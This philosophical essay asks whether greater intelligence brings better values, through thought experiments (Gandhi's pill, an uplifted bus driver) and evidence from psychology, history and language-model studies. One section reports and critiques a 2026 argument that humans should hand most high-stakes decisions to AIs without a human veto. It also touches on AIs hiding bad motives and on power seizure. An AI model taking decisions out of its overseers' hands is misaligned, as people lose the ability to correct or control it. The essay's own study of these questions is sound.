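The philosopher Nick Land adapted his version of this choice from an older thought experiment, in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. Land found this example unhelpful and proposed a different pill, which would vastly increase Gandhi's intelligence but might also change what he wants, perhaps radically. Gandhi can't foresee these changes because he would need the pill to think them through. Land says that Gandhi can only take it or refuse it, and that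 his choice depends on whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing.

Land thinks that anyone who decides against thinking contradicts himself. We can't consider whether to think without thinking, so by considering it we have already taken the side of intelligence. He adds that people who refuse to think will eventually lose to people who think.

The first argument wrongly equates ordinary thinking with taking the pill. When Martin wonders whether to accept an uplift, he trusts his own reasoning, and he can recheck any step that looks wrong. Someone can think carefully about brain surgery without having agreed to the operation. We also trust many qualities more than intelligence. Martin would rather leave his house keys with an honest neighbour of average ability than with a brilliant burglar. Land could correctly reply that Martin needs intelligence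 to tell them apart, but Martin uses it to look for honesty. The second argument is about who will survive, which doesn't settle who will be right.

Jessica Taylor, who proposed the obliqueness thesis, partly defends Land. In *Book review* (jessicata, 2024), she argues that values nobody has reflected on are too crude to be worth preserving. A rabbit has no preference about how to arrange the stars, and an unreflective human isn't much better prepared for the question. People have to think to turn their rough inclinations into values that apply to the real universe. She would take the pill herself, though she considers Land overconfident and doesn't think he has shown that a brilliant mind couldn't keep a fixed goal.

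Taylor is right that Martin would lose something by freezing his values at 45, because he would freeze his neglect of pigs along with his hatred of cruelty. But this is a reason to think more, not necessarily to take the pill. One of her readers objected that Gandhi has other options. He could look for a safer way to become more intelligent. He could also work on metaethics first, to better understand what it would mean for his values to be corrupted, or try to find out which ways of thinking lead to correct philosophical conclusions.

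Taylor answered that studying metaethics would change Gandhi's values too. The reader replied that it might not, since some people study metaethics, conclude that there are no moral facts, and keep the values they had. The reader thought these people were overconfident, but their example shows that we don't yet know what correct thinking about metaethics would conclude. That is a good reason for Gandhi to wait if waiting would do little harm, because he can still take the pill next year, but may not want to undo it once he has taken it.

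### A hundred small pills

Gandhi might instead take many weak pills and check after each one whether he still approves of the change. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) describes a version of Gandhi for whom this goes badly, as each pill slightly weakens his reluctance to kill.

Suppose that Gandhi's reluctance to kill starts at 100, that each pill lowers it by 1, and that someone pays him a fortune per pill, which he can give to the poor. At 99 he would still be one of the least dangerous men in India, so the first pill seems worth taking. At every stage, he is content to fall at most five points below his current level. The original Gandhi therefore plans to stop at 95. But once he reaches 95, he is content to fall to 90. After 20 of these plans, he has no reluctance to kill. He approved of every pill when he took it, yet the result would have horrified the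 original Gandhi.

A person can approve of each step of an uplift without approving of the whole change. This can happen to Gandhi even if nobody deceives or hurries him. It wouldn't help if the pills also made him cleverer, because he would only be better at finding reasons to take the next one.

Alexander compares this with playing a computer game late at night. The player promises himself ten more minutes, then wants another ten, and continues until the sun comes up. The remedy is to choose beforehand a stopping time that stands out, such as midnight. Theorists call this a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. At midnight the player has to decide whether to break his rule, and breaking it is harder to dismiss than losing ten minutes' sleep. Gandhi could likewise commit to stopping after five pills.

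A posthuman Martin might be clever enough to escape any commitment he had made as a bus driver, so somebody else would have to enforce it. Such a commitment could also prevent moral improvement. If a slave owner had sworn never to lose more than 5 per cent of his respect for property, he might never have freed anyone. Firm limits therefore suit convictions that a person has excellent reason to keep, such as a reluctance to kill people, better than they suit Martin's views on eating pork. For everything else, Martin could at least compare each new version of himself with the original as well as with the previous one.

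### Would the posthuman still be Martin?

Aristotle thought it would be odd to wish for a friend to become a god, because the friend would no longer exist to enjoy it. *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection* (Walker, 2008) applies this worry to becoming posthuman. If Martin can't survive an uplift, accepting one means arranging his own death and the creation of a stranger.

Whether the posthuman would still be Martin affects whether his consent is enough. Walker describes two experiments that he thought scientists could already attempt: implanting fetal neurons in the brain of a healthy adult, or genetically engineering an embryo to grow a larger brain. The first seems less objectionable, because an adult can agree to take the risk. But Martin's right to do as he likes with his body lasts only as long as he exists. If the posthuman is somebody else, that person never agreed to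 the experiment, any more than the embryo did.

Walker suggests several replies. He imagines a disease that gradually destroys his body, and scientists from Mars who replace each part, including his brain cells, with an artificial one that works equally well. Everyone who knows him thinks he is the same person, though he is no longer biologically human. So perhaps people can survive leaving their species. Another reply is that picturing the change as instant may be the only reason we doubt that Aristotle's friend survives. If Martin became wiser too slowly for anyone to notice from one day to the next, his uplift would look more like a child growing up.

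Even a very fast change may not turn someone into a different person. Walker imagines an island people whose babies turn into adults overnight when they are two days old, already fluent in the local language. The islanders could reasonably insist that the baby and the adult are the same person. He adds that people already shape who they are by choosing their friends and education, and that they might do the same with technology.

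Walker says he is giving only hints, and some are stronger than others. The Martian scientists leave his mind as it was, whereas an uplift would change it. The islanders' babies have no moral convictions to lose. But the comparison with growing up suggests that a person can survive enormous changes if they happen gradually.

Gandhi's hundred pills also changed him gradually. The man at the end may well still be Gandhi, with the same memories, but he is now willing to kill people. Gradual change can preserve a person's identity without preserving anything he cared about, so Martin has reason to worry about his values as well as his identity.

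### Which preferences should count?

Nicholas Agar thinks that we should defer to cognitively superior beings about morality, but he doesn't think we should become them. As Blackford (2021) explains in *Destiny and Desire*, Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which raises people's abilities to roughly the best that humans can now achieve. He rejects radical enhancement, which would take them far beyond Einstein's intellect or Usain Bolt's speed. He argues that some things humans properly value may have no value for other kinds of being, and that humans should judge enhancements by human standards. He thinks we could lose more than we gained by those standards. He predicts that people who no longer aged would become terrified of accidents, and he worries that they would lose their attachment to the people and causes they now love.

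Blackford finds the prediction speculative. He also doubts that all humans share many values, and points out that the shared ones might include a wish to escape human limitations. He thinks a more serious problem is that an uplift changes the standards people later use to judge it.

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience **transformative** if it teaches us something we couldn't learn without having it and also changes the standards by which we evaluate it. Someone who chooses such an experience has to decide whether to prioritize her current preferences or the ones she will have afterwards.

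Suppose that Martin loves driving his bus and having Sunday lunch with his daughter. After the uplift, he finds both dull and is delighted that he accepted. If only his later preferences count, the uplift was a success, but so is any brainwashing that leaves its victim grateful. If only his earlier preferences count, it is hard to see why anyone should grow up, since adult life offers little of what a six-year-old values.

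One of Land's defenders said we should be glad that our early ancestors didn't hold back from becoming more intelligent, though they would have understood little of our morality. We are glad, but we are judging the change by values it gave us. Our ancestors might have judged it differently, and so might those who would have existed in our place.

Blackford thinks it plausible that we can only choose by our present values. But these usually include some openness to new ones. Someone who decides to become a doctor often wants to have a good doctor's values before she knows exactly what they are. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration, and distinguishes it from adventure, such as a young American's trip to Europe to find herself. Nobody has been posthuman yet, so Martin has no role models, and an uplift would be a high-risk adventure for him. Blackford doesn't oppose radical enhancement,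 but he thinks people should approach it through moderate enhancements, pausing regularly to take stock.

This would make it easier to notice a disaster before it was complete. But the people taking stock at the fifth pause would already have had five enhancements, so they could be in the same position as Gandhi considering the sixth pill. Some people should therefore remain unenhanced and take part in the review. They would learn more by watching how Martin treated people who had nothing to offer him than by asking him whether he was glad, since he might be glad whatever had happened to him.

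### The risks of altering moral dispositions

The most dangerous stage of Martin's uplift is the last one, when he can edit his own desires. Fabiano (2018), in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, explains how this could go wrong even for someone with good intentions. Moral dispositions have complicated causes, and changing one of them can have unexpected effects. For instance, a drug that made people more cooperative might also make them more parochial, and so lead to conflict between groups.

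Suppose that Martin and his fellow Liverpool supporters all take such a drug. They become very generous to each other and start to hate Everton supporters. The city is now a worse place to live, even though each of them has become a better friend.

Fabiano also thinks that changes to people's motives could be self-reinforcing and irreversible. If the drug makes Martin stop caring about Everton supporters, he loses his reason to stop taking it. His psychological unity over time is also at risk. Martin's wish to live in a kinder society would be only partly fulfilled if the person who enjoyed that society was a radically changed successor.

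Despite all this, Fabiano concludes that moral enhancement would be extremely desirable if done carefully. People's failure to cooperate exposes humanity to dangers such as nuclear war, and he doubts we can rely on ordinary politics to deal with dramatically new risks. As a safeguard, he recommends some form of virtue theory, which treats good character as a balance between many traits. An acceptable enhancement would preserve that balance and people's identities, fit the evidence from psychology, and make sense even if we are unsure which moral theory is correct.

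These requirements would rule out increasing Martin's loyalty without also increasing his fairness. They don't determine which traits are virtues, since Ines would put courage in the bullring high on her list and leave out pity. The requirement about moral uncertainty helps a little, because it counts against changes that appeal only to people who share Ines's outlook. Martin still has much better reason to accept the early stages of the uplift, which improve his memory and knowledge, than to edit his character.

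### Taking a posthuman's word for it

Suppose Martin accepts the uplift and his daughter Kate does not. One day he tells her that keeping a vegetable garden is wrong, for reasons no human can understand. Kate has to decide whether to dig up her garden.

Philosophers who are suspicious of moral deference would say that Kate will be missing something even if her father is right. Like Ruth when she took her friend's word about meat, Kate won't understand why he is right, and will have to ask him about window boxes. Defenders of deference, including David Enoch, reply that we ought to trust a better judge if doing so reduces the risk of wronging others. This reply is convincing when our mistakes would harm other people. It would be self-indulgent of Kate to go on harming someone while she waited to understand why it was wrong.

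But it assumes she can recognise a better judge. Patients can choose a surgeon by comparing survival rates, but ethics has no comparable figures. Kate could start with the verdicts her father can explain. If his explanations had persuaded her many times, she would have some reason to trust the verdicts he can't explain. Yet a mind so much cleverer than hers might be able to persuade her of anything. She would have better evidence if several posthumans who had started with very different values independently reached the same verdict.

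Martin's advice is also evidence about whether the uplift improved his moral judgement. Suppose Kate thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it did and a 10 per cent chance that it corrupted his judgement instead. He then tells her to poison the local reservoir. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that an improved Martin would say this, and a 1 in 10 chance that a corrupted one would, her confidence that he has improved should fall to about 8 per cent. His advice about vegetables needn't change her confidence if an improved Martin and a corrupted one are equally likely to give it.

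By the same reasoning, a slave owner might have thought it unlikely that a wise man would tell him to free his slaves. His estimate would have come from the values he needed to correct, and Kate can't be certain that hers doesn't. But if freeing his slaves had somehow turned out to be a mistake, he would have lost money, whereas Kate would have killed a town if she poisoned the reservoir and was wrong. So she could reasonably give up her garden on her father's word and still refuse to poison the reservoir.

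### Humans in the service of ants

Perhaps Kate should instead tell her father what she wants and let him work out how to provide it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explains why it could be difficult to instruct a mind far more intelligent than one's own. He writes about superintelligent AI, using imaginary memoirs of humans who serve ants.

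The first group of humans does only what ants can understand, mostly building bridges and spearing anteaters. When a disease strikes, they don't know what to do because they have never studied anything. Another group has more freedom and greatly enjoys killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and release them next to the ant colonies to have more to kill. Humans who may only give information can't explain infection to an ant. Humans who may only act in ways an ant would recognise can lead a sick ant away from its nest, but they can't use an antifungal.

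In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and decides that some would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light.

If ants restrict the humans to ideas that ants can grasp, they lose most of the help that humans could give them. If the ants don't, they have to rely on the humans' theories about wishes that no ant has had. Conitzer isn't sure that such theories can be right or wrong, because an ant that understood space travel would be a very different creature. He thinks people who accept moral realism might feel more comfortable leaving decisions to a superior mind, since that mind could find out what is right. But he asks whether we would be willing to let humanity gradually die out if the right thing turned out to be a universe full of lizards.

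Conitzer sets aside the possibility of enhancing humans, so he doesn't consider someone like Martin. The humans in his memoirs have never been ants, but Martin was once an ordinary human who drove a bus. He remembers how much Sunday lunch with Kate once mattered to him, and he could explain to other posthumans why people would hate to lose such things. This is an advantage, but it might fade. Adults were all once four years old, yet most of them can't understand why a four-year-old insists on the blue cup.

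### The 2026 case for handing over decisions

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humans should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. He wants these AIs to study moral arguments and change their priorities when they find good reasons to, rather than preserve present human values. He thinks they could be more virtuous and more intelligent than people, and could keep up with very rapid technological change.

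He believes that most of the future's possible value depends on moral questions that philosophers haven't settled. He guesses that a future based on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of one guided by the correct view. He also guesses that a future nobody guided would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise, and so less than 1 per cent of the value of the future guided by the correct view. If there are no moral facts, he would have the AIs act for a kind of parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to the number of people who would accept it after ideal reflection.

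He doesn't think taking advice from these AIs would be enough. People correct the moral errors they don't much mind correcting, so the errors that remain are the ones they most want to keep. If an AI told them to take the suffering of wild animals seriously, he expects they would ignore it. He thinks a human veto would be no better than letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

Bentham's Bulldog would hand most decisions over to AIs only after a good deal of testing. He would require strong evidence that they weren't hiding bad motives. Professional philosophers could help judge whether the AIs were good at philosophy, and the AIs would have to do well at smaller tasks, such as running a company. They would also need stable preferences and no wish to make their current values permanent. If the handover came early, he would like humans to have a legal way to take power back.

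He also answers several objections. One is that humans would lose their say. He replies that voters already delegate decisions to representatives, and that most future minds may be digital ones who would otherwise have no say. Humans could keep control of the solar system while the AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. Another objection is that the AIs' values would seem alien to us. He replies that human values will drift far anyway unless somebody locks them in, which he thinks would be worse. He asks us to imagine the ancient Egyptians imposing their values on every later society. A third objection is that a company or government might use its AI to seize power. To prevent this, he suggests acting only on plans that the leading AIs of rival companies agree on.

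If Gandhi can lose his values one pill at a time, a society can also lose its values gradually over generations, even without a handover. People who refuse the handover therefore can't assume that their descendants will share their morality.

The comparison with chess is weaker. We know that Carlsen is better than a beginner because he wins, but ethics has no equivalent of winning. Philosophers could test an AI on arguments they can follow, but the case for handing over power depends heavily on its being right about arguments they can't follow. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that once we are confident of the AI's philosophical ability, we could ask it whether its conclusions are objectively true or merely ones it finds appealing. But a sincerely mistaken AI would give us the same assurance as one that was right. His point about resistance also applies to bad advice, since people would resist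 an AI's worst moral mistakes as strongly as its best discoveries and might be unable to tell them apart.

The comparison with elected representatives has a similar weakness. Voters can remove representatives who do badly, but even with a legal right to take back power from a superintelligence, people might be no more able to do so than ants would be to dismiss Conitzer's Council.

A veto also needn't cover every decision. Kate can follow her father's advice about the garden, since she can replant it if she changes her mind, and still refuse to poison the reservoir. Similarly, humans could accept an AI's judgement where they could undo the results and keep a veto where they couldn't. The drawback is that if we urgently ought to do something drastic and irreversible, we would probably do it too late. But we would also have time to find out whether the mind that recommended it had become wiser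 than us or just harder to argue with.

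## What does the evidence from people and machines show?

Psychologists can't test a posthuman, but they have compared people who differ in intelligence or moral training, and they have begun to test machines. Their studies usually measure only part of morality, such as what people believe is right, how well they recognise moral reasons, how they expect to feel, or what they do.

### Moral reasoning or verbal ability?

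The Defining Issues Test, one of the most widely used tests of moral reasoning, gives people short dilemmas. In the best known, a man named Heinz considers stealing the only drug that might save his dying wife because he can't afford it. People rate and rank a list of considerations, such as whether the law ought to be upheld and which values should govern how people treat each other. The list includes some meaningless items that sound impressive, to identify people who pick whatever seems profound.

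People score high on the Defining Issues Test, which Rest devised, when they put ideals that everyone could share and criticise ahead of self-interest or established rules. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) reviews 25 years of results from the test. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the variation in scores is associated with education, in samples ranging from schoolchildren to people with doctorates. In a dozen studies with 755 students in total, scores rose by 0.8 standard deviations between the first and last years of college, a large gain.

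Clever teenagers also do well on the Defining Issues Test. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?*, tested two groups of adolescents from the top 0.5 per cent of intellectual ability. These teenagers outscored both their average peers and college freshmen four or five years older. However, Sanders et al. concluded that the advantage seemed to come from verbal ability, and they could not confirm that the test measured anything else.

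Rest and colleagues disagree. They cite a review of more than 20 studies in which scores on the test predicted things that verbal ability and general intelligence did not. They also report that scores were significantly related to 32 of 47 measures of good conduct and professional decision-making. If there were no relationship, we would expect only two or three of the 47 to pass the usual threshold by chance. This is decent evidence that the test measures something relevant to conduct, though researchers are more likely to publish studies that find a relationship than studies that don't.

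Even if Sanders and her co-authors are right, the test might still measure moral understanding. Moral arguments consist of words, so people who are good with words may understand them better. A more serious problem is that the test measures whether people recognise a good reason, and nobody taking it has to produce an argument. Narvaez and Bock (2002) contrast it with an older interview, in which people have to explain their reasoning coherently and training in moral philosophy helps. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development, in *About the DIT*, defends the multiple-choice format by arguing that people often can't put their thinking into words. That may be true, but Hills counts both explaining in one's own words and applying the explanation to a new case among the abilities that make up moral understanding.

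Its scoring also depends on a judgement about which reasons are good. Rest and his colleagues explicitly exclude Nietzsche's opinion that cooperation is a ploy by which the weak hold down the strong. Ines, who thinks the strong may use the weak, would therefore get a low score however well she understood the alternatives. Scores also correlate with political attitudes, typically between 0.40 and 0.65, and the highest scorers are generally more liberal. In the 1980s Nicholas Emler and his colleagues asked right-wing students to answer as a radical would, and their scores went up. Apparently they already recognised the supposedly more advanced reasons but didn't agree with them.

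### Bright children and vegetarians

Other researchers have asked directly what intelligent people believe. Catharine Gale and her colleagues used a British study that had measured the IQs of 8,170 children at age ten and asked what they ate when they were thirty. Each additional 15 points of childhood IQ multiplied the odds of being vegetarian by 1.38, or by 1.20 after the researchers allowed for sex, social class and qualifications. The larger figure would raise a typical person's chance of being vegetarian from 4.5 per cent, the rate in the whole group, to about 6 per cent. About a third of the self-described vegetarians also said that they ate fish or chicken.

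Ian Deary, David Batty and Gale looked at the attitudes of about 7,000 people from the same study. Those who had been brighter at ten were, on average, less racist at thirty and more in favour of women having jobs. This fits John Harris's view that better reasoning corrects prejudice. But clever children may also be quicker to pick up the opinions of educated people, which in Britain around 2000 included disapproving of racism. A bright child born in 1770 might have picked up a sophisticated defence of the slave trade. Both studies measured beliefs and reported habits, not whether anyone understood the reasons for them.

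The association may not exist in young children. Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016), in *Individual Differences in Moral Development*, gave 129 German children aged six to eight a non-verbal intelligence test and four stories about ordinary misdeeds, such as stealing another child's sweets. All the children said all four acts were wrong. The researchers then asked the children how they would feel after doing the same things, and why. Children who expected to feel bad because the victim would be hurt got full marks for moral motivation, while those who expected to feel bad because the teacher might find out got half marks.

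The correlation between intelligence and moral motivation was 0.04. With so few children, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.14 and 0.21, so the study rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one. Intelligence didn't predict the children's reasons for condemning the acts either. Beißert and Hasselhorn suggest that earlier researchers found a link partly because their abstract dilemmas favoured people who were good at philosophising. Their own intelligence test was non-verbal, so the study doesn't show whether children who are good with words would have done better. Children who expect to feel guilty about stealing sweets may also still steal them.

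### Ethics professors and their dinners

Ethics professors know far more about moral arguments than most people, but are probably no more intelligent than other professors. Comparing the two groups of professors is therefore a good test of whether moral knowledge improves conduct.

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight matters, including eating meat, voting, giving to charity, donating blood and keeping in touch with one's mother. About 60 per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating beef or pork as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the remaining professors. But the three groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported eating meat at their previous evening meal.

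An earlier version of the paper, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), reports that the ethicists did not behave significantly better than both of the other groups on any issue. Their conduct matched their opinions unusually closely on voting but unusually poorly on charity.

Surveys depend on honest answers, so Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent the professors e-mails that looked as if they came from students. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reports that ethicists answered 62 per cent and non-philosophers 58 per cent, not a significant difference. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98 per cent of their students' e-mails answered about 64 per cent of the test e-mails. In a separate study, Schwitzgebel found that obscure contemporary ethics books were about 50 per cent more likely to be missing from academic libraries than comparable philosophy books on other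 subjects.

*The Behavior of Ethicists*, an overview by the same pair, concludes that on average ethicists behave indistinguishably from other professors. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (2013), they describe this as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has much effect on what people do. The challenge isn't decisive, because perhaps people who find it hard to behave well are drawn to ethics and would behave worse without it. But if better moral reasoning made people much better, we would expect to see some sign of that in people who reason about morality for a living.

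In a later, more encouraging experiment, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or charity. Each student read an article and attended a 50-minute class. The researchers then obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. Forty-three per cent of students in the meat group said that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29 per cent in the charity group.

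So moral teaching can change conduct a little, at least for a while. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors don't know which part of the teaching worked. Some students watched a video about factory farms, which may have moved them more than any argument did. The teaching also didn't make the students more intelligent, so they resemble Martin when he learned about pigs.

### Philosophers and the order of questions

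The two posthuman Martins reached opposite conclusions about pig farms because they had considered the same points in a different order. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether order also affects real experts' judgments. In 2012 they gave moral puzzles to 324 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 753 people with graduate degrees in other subjects and 1,389 people without a graduate degree. In trolley cases like Greene's, people who read about pushing a man into the trolley's path before reading about diverting the trolley were more likely to judge the two acts equally bad.

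The order of the cases influenced the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It even influenced which general principles they later endorsed, such as the principle that using someone's death as a means is worse than merely foreseeing it. In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to help philosophers resist the effect by having them pause and consider other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effect, which was no smaller among people who said they were experts on these problems.

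These experiments measured the stability of beliefs, and an unstable belief is a sign of poor understanding. If someone understands why pushing the man is wrong, the order of the questions shouldn't change their answer. A defender of uplift could reply that philosophers still have ordinary human memories, and that a mind able to consider every order at once would avoid the problem. Such a mind might at least notice it. But the two Martins had each reconsidered everything and still held their own conclusions.

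### Good at arithmetic, and biased

Intelligence might also make people better at defending what they already think. To investigate this, Dan Kahan and his colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a test of numerical skill and some invented data. In one version of the data, 223 of the patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75 per cent of the users improved, compared with 84 per cent of the others, but many people see 223 and conclude that the cream works. More numerate people were more likely to get this right.

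Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether banning concealed handguns had reduced crime. The researchers swapped the labels for some of them, so that the correct answer pleased conservatives in one version and liberals in the other. Among less numerate people, those whose politics fitted the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics didn't. Among highly numerate people, the gap was 45 points. The highly numerate seem to have done the extra arithmetic mainly when they disliked the obvious answer.

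Later attempts to repeat this result have been mixed, so we shouldn't conclude that cleverness always makes bias worse. The experiment concerned a factual question rather than a moral one, but moral conclusions often depend on facts that people would prefer not to be true. For 45 years Martin believed that farm animals don't feel much, which was a convenient belief because he ate them most days. If Kahan is right, a faster Martin would still need a reason to check that belief, and he might use his speed to scrutinize only the evidence against it.

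### What psychopaths know

An intelligent psychopath seems to be a real example of someone who knows what is right and doesn't care. Philosophers have argued about such people for decades, and the evidence doesn't clearly support either side.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders of similar intelligence, all in British secure hospitals. He asked them about moral violations, such as one child hitting another, and about breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people, including small children, think talking would be fine if the teacher allowed it but hitting would still be wrong. The psychopaths said both would be wrong even with permission. They were also less likely than the other offenders to mention the victim's pain when explaining why hitting was bad.

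This could mean that psychopaths don't understand the difference between morality and convention, or they may have condemned everything to look reformed. To rule out the second explanation, Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues told 109 prisoners in advance how many of the acts on a list most people would consider wrong even without a rule against them, so that condemning everything no longer helped. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores sorted the acts about as well as the rest, though some individual psychopathic traits were linked to poorer performance.

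A larger comparison gave similar results. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. They found that psychopathy had a correlation of about 0.16 with unusual moral judgements and about 0.10 with poorer moral reasoning. What psychopaths say about right and wrong therefore differs surprisingly little from what other people say, given how differently psychopaths treat people.

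Psychopaths therefore seem to have largely normal moral beliefs but perhaps a gap in their understanding, since those in Blair's study often left out the most important reason why an act was wrong. An internalist can still deny that their moral judgements are sincere, and none of these studies can refute that. Either way, ordinary intelligence and a working knowledge of morality don't guarantee decent behaviour.

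David Pearce would blame the gap in their understanding, because he thinks callous people can't adequately represent other people's pain. Harma Meffert and her colleagues tested something close to this by scanning the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men while they watched films of hands caressing or hurting each other. The regions that respond when a person is touched or hurt were less active in the psychopaths than in the other men. The difference became much smaller when the researchers told everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt. Brain activity doesn't prove that somebody knows what pain is like, but these men seem to have had at least some of the ability Pearce thinks they lack, and they didn't use it unless asked.

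### Rising test scores and falling violence

History offers much larger samples, but too many things change at once to be sure what caused what. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the best-known historical case for a link between intelligence and morality in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, and they rose most on questions that require abstract reasoning. Pinker calculates that an average teenager of today would have scored about 130 in 1910. He also argues that violence has declined over the long run, partly because people became better at abstract reasoning. In his view, people who can think about hypothetical cases find it easier to imagine being in somebody else's position. He borrows this idea from Singer's escalator.

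The timing fits poorly, because most of the fall in European murder rates happened centuries before anybody took an intelligence test. Pinker himself credits that fall largely to stronger governments and trade. In the United States, the murder rate roughly doubled between 1960 and 1980 while test scores kept rising. Pinker relies on the link with intelligence mainly for the period since the Second World War, when attitudes to minorities, women, children and animals changed quickly. But television, contraception and wealth also spread in those decades, and they may explain some of that change.

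Critics also question whether wars have declined. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb argue that the largest wars are so rare and so destructive that a few peaceful decades are almost no evidence of a decline. Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the peace since 1945 would have to last at least another century to differ statistically from the pattern of the previous two hundred years. It's also unclear whether people in 1910 were less intelligent than people today. Many researchers think the gains in IQ scores since then reflect practice with abstract puzzles at school more than a general rise in intelligence, and being good at such puzzles doesn't prevent someone from voting for a war.

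### Scientists under Hitler

Scott Aaronson observes that very few great scientists backed Nazism, which is at least an observation about unusually intelligent individuals. Dung adds that most outstanding researchers quickly left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler. But the regime dismissed Jewish academics from their posts in 1933, and many of the most famous exiles were Jewish. Fleeing persecution is sensible, but it isn't evidence of superior moral insight. Max Planck and Otto Hahn, who weren't Jewish, stayed in Germany.

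Heisenberg, the exception Dung mentions, worked on the German nuclear programme but never joined the Nazi party, and there are worse cases. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, praised Hitler in print as early as 1924 and later campaigned against what they called Jewish physics. Pascual Jordan, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, joined the party and its brownshirts. The philosopher Martin Heidegger also joined the party, although he had spent his career thinking about how to live. Nearly half of German doctors became members, a much higher proportion than in the general population.

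Clever people also ran the Nazi regime. Eight of the fifteen men who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates. After the war, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave intelligence tests to the leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg. Their average score was about 128, and Hermann Göring scored 138. These cases show that high intelligence, at least within the human range, is compatible with some of the worst conduct in history. They don't show whether intelligent people in general were more or less likely to support Hitler, because we would expect men who had risen to the top of a government to be brighter than average.

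### What people expect of clever minds

Many people find a link between intelligence and goodness plausible. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, mostly British. The studies measured whether people believe in the link, not whether it exists.

In one of the experiments, which amounts to an uplift, some participants read about Tom, who has very low intelligence until a pill raises it to a superhuman level. Others read about OmegaAI, a computer system that improves just as dramatically because of a technical breakthrough. Participants rated how moral Tom or OmegaAI was before and after the change, on a scale from one to seven. The rating rose by only about 0.2 points for Tom but by about 1.1 points for OmegaAI.

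Myers and Everett then separated moral competence (knowing what is right) from moral motivation (wanting to do it), and told participants to think only of instrumental intelligence. Participants still expected a more intelligent OmegaAI to care more about helping others, avoiding harm and being fair, by about 1.1 standard deviations. For Tom the increase was about 0.6. In the last study, the researchers asked directly what the change in intelligence would do. People expected it to improve moral competence most, by 1.25 standard deviations for both Tom and OmegaAI, but they also expected it to improve moral motivation by about 0.9.

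Becoming more moral raised an agent's perceived intelligence more than becoming more intelligent raised its perceived morality. This doesn't quite fit a halo effect, in which people who like one thing about somebody assume everything else about them is good too. In the last study, participants expected greater intelligence to make both Tom and OmegaAI more trustworthy but also more dangerous.

People may also think differently about uplifts that sound more artificial. Myers and Everett cite earlier work in which participants saw humans given superhuman abilities by brain technology as less moral and less human. Intuitions that change this much with the description are a poor guide to how a posthuman would behave. They matter more as a warning, because someone who expects a clever mind to mean well has less reason to check whether it does.

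### Language models

Large language models, which are AI systems that produce text, vary widely in ability, so researchers can compare how weaker and stronger ones answer the same moral questions. But they are a poor substitute for the alien in the thought experiment because they learned from human writing.

More capable models tend to agree with people more. Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad and Kazuhiro Takemoto (2025) gave 52 models dilemmas in which a driverless car must hit one group or another. Among models whose developers publish their size, the bigger ones generally made choices closer to those of the average person. Myers and Everett accept this pattern but attribute it largely to developers deliberately training models to behave acceptably, and they point out that it breaks down if that training is skipped or removed. Agreement with the average person is also a measure of belief,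 and the average person may be wrong about these dilemmas.

People also like the reasons models give. Danica Dillion and her colleagues (2025) asked 900 Americans to compare moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the ethics column of the *New York Times*, which a professional philosopher writes. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. The result is impressive, but the ratings measure how good the advice seemed, and developers train models to produce answers that people like.

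MoReBench, a stricter test that Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues released in 2025, looks at the reasoning itself. It contains 1,000 moral situations and more than 23,000 points that experts thought a good answer should include or avoid. Neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predicted its score. This is some evidence against the argument that a mind that gets better at reasoning in general will get better at moral reasoning too. But this is only one benchmark, and models have become much more capable since.

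Models also share some of our weaknesses. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found that several leading models were more biased towards doing nothing than human participants. Most of the models also tended to answer no, so they could give opposite advice about the same dilemma depending on whether they were asked about acting or refraining.

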